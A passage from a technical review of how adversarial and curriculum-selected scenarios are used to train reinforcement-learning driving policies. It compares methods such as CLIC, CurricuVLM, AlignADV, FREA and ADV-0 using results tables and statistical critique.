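| Random | 75.4 ± 2.7 | 55.5 ± 4.6 | 87.4 ± 2.9 |
| Prioritised experience replay | 74.2 ± 4.1 | 55.1 ± 2.8 | 86.0 ± 4.7 |
| Preset, by initial predicted difficulty | 73.0 ± 2.3 | 53.2 ± 4.3 | 85.0 ± 3.2 |

CLIC did better than random selection on risky scenarios and no worse on simple ones. If the spreads are standard deviations, its overall lead of 4.4 points over random selection is more than twice the standard error, but its lead of 2.2 points over training on recent failures is not. The prediction network may therefore add little to a plain list of recent failures. CLIC's lead also depends on tuning. Niu and colleagues chose the training algorithm's exploration setting by experiment, and when they raised it from 0.1 to 0.15, CLIC's success rate fell to 76.5%. The CLIC policy also drove 8% slower than the one trained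 on random scenarios, with jerkier acceleration.

The bottom row shows one of the few direct tests of an easy-to-hard order in driving, and the order brought no gain over random selection. The test is confounded, because moving through the bands in equal stages also changed how often each kind of scenario came up. The bands also described an untrained policy, so they became less accurate as the policy learned.

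CLIC makes scenarios harder as training proceeds, without a preset schedule. Niu and colleagues saved the policy and the prediction network after each of ten rounds, then tested each policy on the scenarios that each network selected. Later policies generally did better on a given selection, and later selections were generally harder for a given policy, although the first-round policy did better on some later selections than on earlier ones. Scenarios that are hard for a trained policy may therefore be easy for one early in training, which is difficult to reconcile with ranking scenarios on a single scale of risk.

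The test scenarios came from the same library as the training scenarios. Ten rounds of 128 draws cover at most 2% of that library, so memorising individual scenarios cannot explain the results. But all the attacks came from one generator and took place on one kind of road.

### From crash descriptions to new scenarios

Sheng and colleagues designed CurricuVLM to explain what the policy did wrong, which a collision probability does not show, and to use that explanation to create scenarios. When the policy has an unsafe encounter during training, a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, receives a few key frames and describes the type of collision, where the vehicles were and how the policy responded. After 20 such events, a language model reads all the descriptions together and lists the common pattern, the probable cause, a recommendation and the areas around the car that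 need practice. Sheng and colleagues used GPT-4o for both tasks.

In one of their examples, other vehicles repeatedly merge into the ego vehicle's lane, and rear-end collisions follow. The analysis attributes the collisions to short following distances and late reactions, recommends adjusting speed and position earlier, and identifies "Left/Right" as the critical area.

The generator then changes the path of one other car in a recorded Waymo scenario. Its objective is to find the path that is most probable given the diagnosis, which Sheng and colleagues break down as

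P(both paths | diagnosis, history) ∝ P(other car's path | history) × P(ego path | other car's path, history) × P(diagnosis | both paths)

The history consists of the map and the movements of both cars so far. As in CAT, DenseTNT proposes candidate paths and supplies the first factor, and the policy's recent runs approximate the second. In practice each candidate path i gets the score

score(i) = P_i × Σ_j Σ_t Q_jt × D_ijt

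where P_i is the predicted probability of the path, and Q_jt is the probability that the policy follows its past run j up to time step t. D_ijt is λ^t, with λ between 0 and 1, if the two cars collide at step t and the other car is then in a critical area. Otherwise it is zero.

This score is close to CAT's, with an added filter for direction. If a braking car ahead scores 0.10 and a cut-in from the left scores 0.06, CAT's rule selects the braking car. If the diagnosis is "left", the braking car's score drops to zero and CurricuVLM selects the cut-in. CurricuVLM also searches the paths of all nearby vehicles, whereas CAT changes only the path of the vehicle labeled in the dataset.

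The share of episodes with a generated danger grows according to

p_t = min(κ × (t/T) × p_max, p_max)

Here t is the current training step, T is the total number of steps, κ sets how fast the share rises, and p_max is its upper limit. For example, with κ = 2 and p_max = 0.8, the share is 40% after a quarter of training and stays at 80% from halfway on. Sheng and colleagues call this mechanism adaptive, but the formula does not include the policy's performance. The kind of danger adapts to the policy, while its frequency follows a fixed schedule, as in SAGE.

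### Results on Waymo scenarios

Sheng and colleagues trained on 400 recorded scenarios and tested on 100 others, first as recorded and then with attacks from their own generator. Every method in the table was trained for a million steps with three seeds. TD3 and SAC are standard reinforcement learning algorithms, trained here without generated dangerous scenarios. CurricuVLM uses TD3. The figures are percentages.

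| Method | Route completed, recorded | Crash rate, recorded | Route completed, attacks | Crash rate, attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 72.9 ± 0.4 | 18.9 ± 1.7 | 65.2 ± 1.4 | 39.7 ± 1.0 |
| SAC | 67.9 ± 1.1 | 18.3 ± 0.9 | 63.2 ± 1.2 | 30.5 ± 2.3 |
| CAT | 73.0 ± 3.9 | 15.5 ± 1.7 | 66.6 ± 4.4 | 32.1 ± 2.1 |
| CLIC | 68.3 ± 0.6 | 15.1 ± 1.4 | 64.3 ± 0.4 | 26.2 ± 1.2 |
| CurricuVLM | 76.2 ± 2.3 | 16.0 ± 0.8 | 73.4 ± 1.7 | 25.1 ± 1.2 |

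Methods that added safety constraints to the learning algorithm, or imitated expert driving, completed less than 60% of their routes in recorded traffic.

Compared with TD3 alone, CurricuVLM reduced crashes under attack by nearly 15 percentage points and completed more of its routes. It had almost the same crash rate as CLIC but higher route completion. Part of that advantage may come from the learning algorithm. Niu and colleagues built CLIC on SAC, and CLIC's route completion and average speed in this comparison are close to those of SAC alone. When Sheng and colleagues ran CurricuVLM with SAC, its crash rate in recorded traffic fell from 18% to 15%, about the same as CLIC's, while route completion hardly changed.

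They also removed parts of the method one at a time and tested the results under attack.

| Version | Route completed | Crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 73.4 ± 1.7 | 25.1 ± 1.2 |
| No language-model analysis | 67.6 ± 0.7 | 32.6 ± 0.5 |
| Dangers generated before training | 66.8 ± 4.2 | 31.5 ± 3.5 |
| Rule-based paths instead of DenseTNT | 60.8 ± 5.0 | 29.4 ± 3.0 |
| "Without curriculum" | 65.2 ± 1.4 | 39.7 ± 1.0 |

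The figures in the last row match those of TD3 alone on every measure that Sheng and colleagues report, so this version apparently trained without any generated danger. The 15-point difference therefore shows the value of including danger, rather than of gradually raising its share. Generating the dangers during training did help, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that attacks prepared in advance were less useful than CAT's updated ones.

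### Letting the model edit the path

In CurricuVLM, the language model only narrows down the choice among paths that another network has proposed. *VILTA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets a vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, change the path itself. VILTA selects the car closest to the ego vehicle within a hazard zone and assigns it a manoeuvre from a fixed table. For instance, a car ahead in the same lane brakes suddenly, and one in the lane to the left cuts in. A simple motion model and the map supply an ordinary path, Gemini edits it to carry out the manoeuvre, and a controller makes the result physically possible. Like CurricuVLM, VILTA uses a vision-language model, but it does not choose dangers by looking for weaknesses in the policy.

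Chen and colleagues trained policies in one town in the CARLA simulator and tested them in that town and two others. The table shows averages over the three towns. VLM-RL uses a vision-language model to compute rewards.

| Method | Route completed, hazardous | Crash rate, hazardous | Route completed, normal | Crash rate, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLM-RL | 70% | 48% | 85% | 25% |
| CAT | 63% | 57% | 88% | 29% |
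| VILTA | 79% | 34% | 90% | 21% |

VILTA's own editor produced the hazardous tests, which favours VILTA. In normal traffic, VILTA's policy crashed in fewer episodes than CAT's but had about three times as many collisions per kilometre.

A side experiment in the training town is more relevant to curricula. When the policy trained on one hazardous scenario for every two normal ones, the original setting, it crashed in 50% of hazardous tests. With one for every four, eight or sixteen normal scenarios, it crashed in 27% to 30%. Chen and colleagues kept each ratio constant throughout training, so reducing the share of hazardous scenarios was enough to make the policy better at handling them.

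### Known failures and unknown dangers

A method that learns from failures can only respond to the failures it has observed. CLIC's library contains only cars on a straight highway, so it will never select a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van. Training on observed failures could still help with new dangers if the failures share a cause. For example, a policy that reacts late to cut-ins may also react late to pedestrians, and practice with one might help with the other.

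The driving results so far offer little support for this. CurricuVLM's crash-rate advantage over CAT appeared only under attacks from CurricuVLM's own generator. In recorded traffic, the crash rates of CAT, CLIC and CurricuVLM were within a percentage point of each other, but recorded traffic is a weak test of how a policy handles new dangers.

Some of the same researchers later ran a more direct test. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) took pretrained models that drive from camera images and trained them further on one danger, a pedestrian who emerges from behind a parked vehicle. This further training used demonstrations from a rule-based expert rather than trial and error. They then tested whether the models would stop at stop signs, a task the further training did not include.

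| Model | Stops at stop signs before pedestrian training | After pedestrian training |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 10.0% | 21.5% |
| ReCogDrive | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The pedestrian training helped one model slightly and the other hardly at all. It may also have made stopping at stop signs harder to learn. After four rounds of stop-sign training, AutoVLA stopped correctly 90% of the time if it started from the original model, but only 60% if it had been through pedestrian training first. For ReCogDrive the figures were 67% and 36%. Stopping at a sign means following a rule rather than escaping a hazard, so the pedestrian training might have transferred better to another sudden danger.

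Luo and colleagues also found that a model can reduce its collisions by learning to brake whether or not a pedestrian is there. They had paired each pedestrian scene with a copy in which nobody steps out. When they removed these copies from ReCogDrive's training, its collision-free rate rose from 75% to 94%, but its forward progress in scenes without a pedestrian fell from 0.67 to 0.22 on a normalised scale. Both training that targets failures and tests of whether it worked therefore need harmless versions of the dangerous scenes.

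### What the diagnosis adds to a failure score

CurricuVLM's crash rate under attack rose from 25.1% to 32.6% without the language-model analysis, a large difference for three seeds. But the version without it also used a different method to choose dangerous scenarios, aiming recorded vehicles at the points where a collision was most likely, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the analysis.

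The diagnosis also may not need language. The generator uses only the critical areas from the analysis, which are some combination of front, behind, left and right. The simulator already has the position of every car at the moment of a collision, so counting these positions over the last 20 crashes could produce a similar list.

Both methods found weaknesses that experimenters had deliberately introduced into a driving policy. Niu and colleagues made a trained policy less aware of cars ahead on its left. CLIC then chose scenarios with a car there 27.9% of the time, compared with 17.2% for the unimpaired policy. Sheng and colleagues disabled the distance sensors on one side at a time, and CurricuVLM placed most of its dangerous cars on that side. CLIC's result shows that a failure score can find at least this kind of weakness without a language model. Neither experiment tested whether training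 on the selected scenarios made the impaired policy safer.

The quality of the analysis seems to matter. CurricuVLM worked about equally well with GPT-4o and the smaller Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, and less well with Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-13B. Timing matters too. When Sheng and colleagues waited for 30 events before each analysis instead of 20, the crash rate under attack rose to about 35%, higher than without any analysis. An outdated diagnosis may do harm, or results may vary more between runs than the spreads indicate. Sheng and colleagues also offer a proof that training converges to the best policy, but the proof assumes that the analysis measures the policy's weaknesses accurately.

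Xia, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From Failures to Fixes*, tested language-model selection against random selection. Their method, SERA, uses a language model to read logs of a driving system's failures and recommend recordings for further training. A second pass looks for gaps in the recommendations and revises them. UniAD, one of the systems tested, had a driving score of 33.6 before further training. Its score fell to 32.2 after training on random recordings and to 33.3 with the first recommendations, but rose to 35.1 with the revised ones. Two other camera-based systems showed the same pattern. Choosing recordings for their relevance to past failures worked better than choosing at random, but the first recommendations left all three systems slightly worse than before, and only the revised ones improved them. Xia and colleagues did not compare the language model with a numerical failure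 score.

An improvement after adding a vision-language model is weak evidence that the model's understanding of danger caused it. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) used such a model to adjust rewards rather than to choose scenarios, and the rate of catastrophic outcomes in dense MetaDrive traffic fell from 31.6% to 19.4%. But when they analysed the model's signals in another driving task, they found no evidence that the signals predicted collisions.

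The pedestrian experiment gives the best-controlled result for a plain failure score. Luo and colleagues divided the scenarios into four bands by time to collision and measured ReCogDrive's failure rate in each. They then allocated new training scenarios in proportion to those rates, with a small minimum for every band. This method applies CLIC's weighting rule to groups of scenarios. They compared it with three alternatives that started from the same model and had the same number of training steps.

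| How new scenarios were allocated | Collision-free rate |
|---|---|
| By failure rates, updated each round | 75.1% |
| By failure rates from the first round only | 72.3% |
| Equally across the bands | 69.1% |
| At random | About 69% |

Allocating scenarios by failure rate raised the collision-free rate by about six points without any written diagnosis. Roughly half of that gain remained when the failure rates were not updated after the first round. The other 2.8 points depended on updating them as the model's weaknesses changed, but this is a small difference for a test of 200 scenarios.

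## Keeping generated dangers solvable: AlignADV

CLIC's selection rule keeps choosing scenarios in which no driver could avoid a crash, because the policy fails them every time. To prevent this, Mei and colleagues' method, AlignADV, first trains the scenario generator to produce attacks that a competent driver can escape. It then selects the scenarios the policy trains on according to where the policy is likely to fail.

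### What a policy learns from an unavoidable crash

If a car in the next lane swerves into the ego vehicle from so close that neither braking nor steering can prevent a crash, the policy receives the same penalty for every action and so learns nothing about how to respond.

The penalty can still change what the policy does earlier, when its actions can affect the outcome. The policy can avoid being next to the other car by hanging back or stopping. Because the other car looks harmless until it swerves, the policy also learns to hang back from cars that really are harmless.

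More skill does not solve this problem because, in the earlier model of a policy that learns to stand still, practice can reduce the losses from severe scenarios only if they are solvable. If a share α of scenarios is unsolvable, even a policy that never fails in ordinary traffic averages only 1 − 2α by driving, so standing still is better once α exceeds one half.

A near miss, by contrast, includes an example of a successful escape. University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026) reports that training on both near misses and crashes improved a vehicle's safety performance by 90% in tests at the university's Mcity track. Near misses were about a thousand times as common as crashes in simulated testing, so they are much easier to collect.

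### Training the generator with an expert driver

AlignADV starts from DenseTNT, the traffic-prediction network that CAT and SAGE also use. Mei and colleagues fine-tune it before the driving policy begins to train:

1. For each recorded scenario, the network proposes 32 paths for one other car.
2. A rule-based expert drives the ego vehicle through the scenario once for each path. The path counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of the route.
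3. If a scenario has both solvable and unsolvable paths, the algorithm forms pairs with one of each and marks the solvable path as preferred. It skips scenarios in which every path is solvable. If none is, it prefers the path on which the expert gets further, provided the difference is more than 2% of the route.
4. The network trains on these pairs by direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred paths more probable and rejected ones less so.

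For a preferred path w and a rejected path l, the loss is

−log σ( β × [ log(G(w)/G_ref(w)) − log(G(l)/G_ref(l)) ] )

G is the probability the network now assigns to a path, G_ref is the probability it assigned before fine-tuning, σ is the logistic function and β is 0.05. If fine-tuning doubles the probability of the solvable path and halves the probability of the unsolvable one, the bracket equals log 4, or 1.39, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.659.

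This loss does not reward danger. AlignADV introduces danger in a later step, when it selects an attack from the network's proposals much as CAT does, favouring plausible paths that would hit the car driven by the current policy. Fine-tuning could therefore have made the proposals solvable by making them harmless, so Mei and colleagues also measured how dangerous and how varied the proposals were.

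| Generator | Unsolvable paths | Solvable | Average minimum time to collision | Average distance between paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 606 | 96.05% | 0.582 s | 2.77 m |
| After fine-tuning | 20 | 99.87% | 0.577 s | 2.71 m |

The number of unsolvable paths fell by 97%, while time to collision and variety hardly changed. In Mei and colleagues' examples, aggressive cut-ins, risky left turns across the ego vehicle's path and tight side-by-side driving replaced sideswipes from the next lane.

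The stable average is weaker evidence than it looks, because fine-tuning moved fewer than 4% of all paths out of the unsolvable group. Even if time to collision had risen by a full second on each of those paths, the overall average would have risen by less than 0.04 seconds.

The counts fit 32 paths for each of the study's 480 recorded scenarios, or 15,360 in all, so they seem to cover every path the network proposes. The policy trains only against the selected attacks, the ones most likely to hit it. Unsolvable paths are probably more common among these, which would explain how removing so few paths could affect training.

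Time to collision could not have replaced the expert, because the same value can occur whether or not braking can prevent a crash. At a closing speed of 6 metres per second, a time to collision of 0.58 seconds leaves a gap of 3.5 metres, and braking at 5.2 m/s² prevents a crash. At 12 metres per second, the same time to collision requires braking at 10.3 m/s², which exceeds the 8 m/s² braking limit assumed in the earlier example.

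### How far the label depends on the expert

A successful run by the expert proves that a scenario is solvable, but a failed run proves nothing, because another driver might have escaped.

The expert follows its lane at roughly the speed of the surrounding traffic. It brakes hard if it predicts a collision from the front or side, and accelerates if a car is about to hit it from behind and the road ahead is clear. It never swerves. If a car cuts in too close for the expert to brake in time, the scenario therefore counts as unsolvable even when the next lane is empty, and fine-tuning makes the generator less likely to propose it. A policy trained this way may get little practice in swerving, which is the only way to avoid some real collisions.

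The 85% rule excludes other useful situations. If the right response is to stop and wait until the nine-second scenario is over, the expert may avoid the crash and still fall short of the required distance. But the rule also prevents a scenario from counting as solvable merely because a car that barely moves would survive it.

The expert is too capable in one respect, because it knows exactly where every other car will be in the coming moments and can start braking before an adversary shows any sign of turning. A policy that relies on sensors could not do this, so some of the 99.87% may be unsolvable in practice for any driver without that foreknowledge. Mei and colleagues suggest replacing the single expert with a group of more advanced ones, which could correct the labels for scenarios that need a swerve. The foreknowledge problem would remain unless the new experts had only the information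 available to the policy.

### Predicting success before a run

Once the attacks are mostly solvable, AlignADV uses a network to predict how likely the current policy is to succeed in each scenario. It trains this network in advance, on runs by policies saved at different stages of training, and gives it a description of the policy as an input. CLIC instead trains a new predictor on fresh results in every round.

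That description, which Mei and colleagues call a behavioural fingerprint, lists the steering and acceleration the policy would choose in 149 fixed situations. Some are typical of the recorded traffic, and others have a very short time to collision. The predictor also receives 20 moments from an earlier policy's run through the scenario, with the action the current policy would take at each. It also receives estimates of the return from those actions, made by the policy's own value networks and those of two pretrained expert policies.

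The predictor was correct in about 73% of cases, compared with 65% for the best simple alternative, which used only a cautious estimate of the return. It was more reliable where predicted success was lowest, with the policy failing in 88.5% of cases in the bottom tenth.

Removing the fingerprint lowered accuracy only from 72.9% to 72.8%, and the 88.5% figure to 87.4%, although Mei and colleagues call it essential. On its own, the fingerprint predicted a policy's average success rate to within about two percentage points. It evidently describes how good a policy is overall, which helps little in predicting which scenarios that policy will fail.

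Like CLIC, AlignADV draws each scenario in proportion to its predicted probability of failure, 1 − p̂, where p̂ is the predicted probability of success. It updates these weights every 25,000 steps, or about 40 times in a training run of a million steps.

### A rising share of attacks

AlignADV also increases the frequency of attacks on a timetable. At the start of an episode it draws a scenario from its library, and with probability 1 − ρ_t it generates a new attack from that scenario, where

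ρ_t = max(ρ_min, 1 − κ × (t/T) × (1 − ρ_min))

Here t is the current step and T is the total number of steps. Mei and colleagues set ρ_min to 0.1 and κ to 2. At the start, ρ is 1 and the probability of a new attack is zero. A quarter of the way through, ρ is 1 − 2 × 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.55, so the probability is 45%. From the halfway point on, ρ stays at 0.1 and the probability stays at 90%. CurricuVLM's timetable has the same form and, like SAGE's, does not depend on how well the policy is doing.

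The real share of dangerous episodes is higher, because AlignADV keeps up to five attacks per recorded scenario in its library and can draw them again. Once the library is full, five out of six entries are attacks. If all entries had equal weight, recorded traffic would make up a sixth of the remaining 10% of episodes, or 1.7% overall. The weighting by predicted failure probably lowers that further. An attack changes the path of only one car, so much of each episode is still ordinary driving, which should reduce the risk that the policy forgets how to drive in normal traffic.

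### Results in normal and adversarial traffic

Mei and colleagues trained policies in MetaDrive on 382 recorded Waymo scenarios and tested them on 98 others, first as recorded and then with attacks. The first three rows of each table compare generators, with scenarios drawn at random. The last three all use the solvable generator but differ in how scenarios are selected. "Fixed ranking" scores scenarios by predefined measures of complexity and risk, and "past results" uses how the policy has performed in each scenario.

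The table shows the results in normal traffic. Its last three columns give the training steps (in thousands) needed to bring the crash rate below 16%, the steps (in thousands) needed to bring route completion above 75%, and the reduction in steps to the crash-rate target compared with CAT.

| Training | Crash rate (%) | Route completed (%) | Cost | Reward | Steps to crash target | Steps to route target | Steps saved |
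|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 18.65 ± 2.70 | 73.69 ± 1.99 | 0.482 ± 0.026 | 49.01 ± 1.99 | Not reached | Not reached | – |
| CAT attacks | 15.95 ± 1.30 | 75.73 ± 1.53 | 0.461 ± 0.003 | 50.68 ± 1.84 | 950 | 858 | Baseline |
| Solvable attacks, random | 14.79 ± 2.57 | 77.84 ± 1.14 | 0.432 ± 0.021 | 53.43 ± 1.53 | 693 | 601 | 27.1% |
| Solvable, fixed ranking | 14.70 ± 2.32 | 74.47 ± 2.44 | 0.468 ± 0.043 | 50.45 ± 2.73 | 876 | Not reached | 7.7% |
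| Solvable, past results | 14.85 ± 1.07 | 77.13 ± 0.69 | 0.434 ± 0.024 | 51.90 ± 1.07 | 913 | 601 | 3.9% |
| Solvable, predicted success | 11.80 ± 1.78 | 79.30 ± 1.54 | 0.404 ± 0.036 | 54.15 ± 1.36 | 564 | 583 | 40.6% |

Under attack, the targets were a crash rate below 36% and route completion above 67%.

| Training | Crash rate (%) | Route completed (%) | Cost | Reward | Steps to crash target | Steps to route target | Steps saved |
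|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 40.31 ± 1.49 | 65.77 ± 1.05 | 0.653 ± 0.008 | 42.23 ± 1.30 | Not reached | Not reached | – |
| CAT attacks | 35.77 ± 1.95 | 67.68 ± 2.39 | 0.634 ± 0.023 | 43.16 ± 1.96 | 950 | 840 | Baseline |
| Solvable attacks, random | 33.27 ± 1.34 | 70.10 ± 1.54 | 0.601 ± 0.017 | 45.39 ± 1.57 | 895 | 619 | 5.8% |
| Solvable, fixed ranking | 35.50 ± 4.37 | 66.21 ± 3.69 | 0.639 ± 0.030 | 42.70 ± 2.58 | 950 | Not reached | 0.0% |
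| Solvable, past results | 34.97 ± 1.85 | 69.22 ± 1.31 | 0.609 ± 0.027 | 44.42 ± 1.30 | 785 | 619 | 17.4% |
| Solvable, predicted success | 31.37 ± 3.51 | 71.66 ± 1.93 | 0.588 ± 0.026 | 46.24 ± 1.91 | 656 | 583 | 30.9% |

The full method, in the bottom row, did best on every measure. Its crash rate was 4.2 percentage points lower than CAT's in normal traffic and 4.4 points lower under attack. It also completed more of its routes than CAT did, so its lower crash rate was not merely the result of driving less.

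Training on solvable attacks worked better than training on CAT's attacks, even when both methods drew scenarios at random. The differences were small (1.2 points in normal traffic and 2.5 under attack), and with three seeds per method, neither would be more than twice its standard error. However, crash rate, route completion, cost and reward were all better in both tests.

Comparing the selection methods is more useful for understanding curricula, because they all use the same generator. Neither ranking scenarios on a fixed scale of difficulty nor selecting them by past results was better than choosing at random. Only selection by predicted success improved on random choice, lowering the crash rate by 3.0 points in normal traffic and 1.9 under attack.

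That lead is promising but uncertain. With three seeds, it would be 1.7 times its standard error in normal traffic and less than one standard error under attack. The gain in training speed is clearer for crashes. The method reached the crash target in 19% fewer steps than random choice in normal traffic and 27% fewer under attack. For route completion in normal traffic, the gap was only 18,000 steps, which seems to be the interval between tests.

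Choosing scenarios by past results may have worked badly because those results were few and old. A million training steps allow for roughly 11,000 full-length episodes, and a full library holds almost 2,300 scenarios, so the policy attempts each one only a handful of times, often long before it is next selected. Choosing from recent failures worked nearly as well as prediction in Niu and colleagues' experiment, where the policy attempted 4,096 scenarios afresh in every round.

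MetaDrive's standard cost counts collisions and departures from the road. If each crash added 1 to the cost, subtracting the crashes from the cost column leaves about 0.30 for the replay baseline and 0.29 for the full method in normal traffic, and 0.25 and 0.27 under attack. The full method may therefore have reduced collisions without making the car leave the road less often, a problem Stoler and colleagues also found with CAT.

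None of the rows removes only the rising timetable, so the experiment does not test whether attacks should become more frequent during training. It does support using solvable attacks and, more tentatively, selection by predicted success.

### Why favouring likely failures can work

Mei and colleagues use "learnability" to mean that a scenario can be solved but still challenges the current policy. The formula p(1 − p) would favour scenarios that the policy passes half the time, whereas AlignADV gives the most weight to scenarios that the policy nearly always fails.

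The two rules agree more than this suggests, because both give more weight to harder scenarios when the success rate is above 50%. As the success rate falls from 90% to 70% to 50%, the failure rate rises from 0.1 to 0.3 to 0.5, and the learnability score rises from 0.09 to 0.21 to 0.25. The rules conflict only below 50%, and even the replay baseline avoids a crash in about 60% of the attacks.

When the success rate is below 50%, the meaning of a high failure rate depends on whether the scenario is solvable. If some policy can always pass the scenario, the failure rate equals regret, so a high rate means the policy being trained still has a lot to learn. This fits Rutherford and colleagues' results with failure rate in robot navigation. MetaDrive's reward for partial progress also helps, because the policy can improve in a scenario before it first succeeds.

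Mei and colleagues compared only the methods in the tables, so whether failure is the best weight remains open. They could have tested p̂(1 − p̂) using the same predictor with almost no extra work.

### How new the test attacks were

Mei and colleagues do not say which generator they used for their adversarial test. It could be CAT's, in which case some test scenarios may be unsolvable, or their own, which would favour the policies trained on solvable attacks. Both generators start from DenseTNT, change the path of one car in a Waymo scene and select attacks in much the same way, so the policy had probably trained on similar attacks even though the test scenes were new to it.

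The results in normal traffic avoid this problem, because no generator altered those scenes. The drop in the crash rate from 18.7% to 11.8% is good evidence that training on generated dangers also helps in recorded driving, but it does not show that the policy can handle unfamiliar kinds of danger.

### Attacks that stop at the edge of the avoidable

AlignADV judges each path as a whole, after a complete run by the expert. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *FREA*, limit the adversary at every step instead. They first estimate the ego vehicle's largest feasible region, the set of states from which some policy could still avoid a collision. Its definition uses the value

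V(s) = min over policies of [ max over time of h(s_t) ]

where h is −1 if the nearest car is more than 10 centimetres away and 18 otherwise. If V is zero or less, at least one policy keeps the ego vehicle clear of every other car from that state onwards. If V is positive, a collision or something very close to one is inevitable.

A network learns V from 300,000 recorded moments of simulated driving, some of them under attack. The adversary then learns to head for a point on the ego vehicle's route as long as the ego vehicle is inside the feasible region and will still be there at the next step. Otherwise, it learns to let the ego vehicle back into the region.

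Against a rule-based driver in the CARLA simulator, FREA caused crashes in about 5% of runs in one town and 6% in another, compared with 38% and 30% for an adversary without the limit. FREA still produced more near misses than ordinary traffic did.

Chen and colleagues also trained driving policies against these adversaries. The table gives crash rates in per cent, averaged over ten runs.

| Trained in | Ordinary traffic, Town05 | Ordinary traffic, Town02 | FREA attacks, Town05 | FREA attacks, Town02 |
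|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 11 | 39 | 39 | 79 |
| Attacks without the limit | 17 | 40 | 36 | 79 |
| FREA attacks | 3 | 40 | 31 | 73 |

Training on attacks without the limit barely helped, and it made the policy worse in ordinary traffic in Town05. Training on FREA's attacks lowered the crash rate in three of the four tests, although two of those used FREA's own attacks. Even the best policy crashed in 73% of attacks in Town02. A rule-based driver crashed in at most 14% of attacks in similar tests, so most of the policy's crashes were probably avoidable.

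Chen and colleagues note that their estimate of the feasible region changes with the training settings because they had limited data. Their adversaries also have no map, and some of them cross solid lines or reverse into the ego vehicle for a second attempt.

### Separating physics from skill

Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *ScenePilot* that FREA's boundary depends on particular driving systems. Escape may still be physically possible from a state where those systems never recover, and such states are valuable for training because they expose a lack of skill. FREA is meant to cover every possible policy, but it can only learn from the drivers in its data, so the objection has some merit.

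ScenePilot measures the two limits separately. A physics score σ compares the gap between the cars with the distance they need to stop, and any sideways movement possible before impact raises the score. If σ is negative, the method treats the crash as unavoidable. A second network learns to estimate the risk that the driving policy will crash. The adversary tries to raise this risk while keeping σ above a threshold ε. Whenever σ falls below ε, or is about to, training switches to raising σ.

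The physics score also depends on assumptions. Ruan and colleagues assume that the ego vehicle brakes at no more than 3 m/s², so it needs 6 metres to stop behind a stationary car from 6 m/s. With the 8 m/s² limit used earlier, it would need 2.25 metres. A car with stronger brakes could therefore avoid a collision in some of the scenarios that ScenePilot rejects.

Ruan and colleagues tested the scenarios as training material by fine-tuning a driving policy separately for each of eight kinds of danger, using eight routes for training and two others for testing. The test scenes came from several generators, and before fine-tuning, the policy crashed in 85.4% of them on average. It crashed in 13.4% after fine-tuning on scenes from ChatScene, another generator, and in 7.2% after fine-tuning on ScenePilot's scenes.

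The average hides large differences between the kinds of danger:

| Danger | Crash rate after ChatScene | Crash rate after ScenePilot |
|---|---|---|
| Lane change | 55.0% | 12.5% |
| Left turn across traffic | 40.0% | 7.5% |
| Obstacle on a straight road | 5.0% | 20.0% |
| Obstacle after a turn | 2.5% | 17.5% |

On the other four, both policies crashed in at most 5% of tests. The two generators differ in many ways, so the comparison cannot show how much of ScenePilot's average lead comes from keeping dangers solvable.

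Ruan and colleagues warn that a policy may learn to stand still if fine-tuning goes on too long, even though the scenarios are solvable. They therefore saved several versions of each policy and reported the one with the fewest crashes among those that completed more than 30% of the route. A policy could meet that condition and still stop early, but the chosen ones also improved on an overall score that includes route completion.

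ScenePilot's threshold ε could be used to set the severity of a curriculum. When ε was between 0 and 0.1, 37.6% of the generator's training runs ended in a crash. This fell to 10.7% for values between 0.2 and 0.3, and to zero at 0.35. Ruan and colleagues cycled through eight values while training the generator, starting each cycle with the most dangerous. Lowering ε gradually while a driving policy trains would raise the risk and keep each danger avoidable according to the physics score, but they did not try this.

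## Adversaries that adapt to the policy, and what can be proved about unseen risks

A fixed scenario generator becomes a weaker opponent as the driving policy improves, because the attacks that still work are ones it rarely generates. ADV-0, the method in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), keeps retraining the generator on whatever the current policy handles badly, so the danger can rise with the policy's ability without a preset schedule.

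### A game between the policy and the adversary

ADV-0 treats training as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The policy maximises its expected return J, and the adversary minimises it:

max over policies of [ min over adversaries of J(policy, adversary) ]

CAT's adversary looks only for collisions. ADV-0's adversary also gains by forcing the ego vehicle off the road or blocking its way, since both reduce the return.

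Without a limit, the adversary could simply ram the ego vehicle. ADV-0 therefore restricts how far its behaviour may move from a model of ordinary traffic, called the prior. The measure is KL divergence, a standard way of comparing two probability distributions. Under this restriction, the ideal adversary chooses path Y for the other car in scenario X with probability

P*(Y | X) ∝ P_prior(Y | X) × exp(−J(Y)/τ)

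where J(Y) is the policy's return when the other car follows path Y. The temperature τ controls how strongly the adversary favours harmful paths over likely ones. The table works through three candidate paths, with invented numbers and returns on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Adversary's path | Prior probability | Policy's return | Chosen at τ = 5 | Chosen at τ = 0.1 | Chosen at τ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
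| Stays in its lane | 70% | 1.0 | 68.1% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Cuts in, leaving a moderate gap | 25% | 0.6 | 26.4% | 39.5% | 0.0% |
| Swerves sharply at the ego vehicle | 5% | 0.4 | 5.5% | 58.4% | 100.0% |

At τ = 0.1, for example, the swerve's weight is 0.05 × e⁻⁴ = 0.00092 and the cut-in's is 0.25 × e⁻⁶ = 0.00062. A high temperature leaves traffic almost as it was, while a very low one produces the worst case every time.

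In ADV-0, policies did best at τ = 0.1. At τ = 5, the attacks rarely exposed a weakness. Results were also worse with τ near zero, probably because the attacks overwhelmed the policy early in training. This fits the argument for limiting danger while a policy is still weak.

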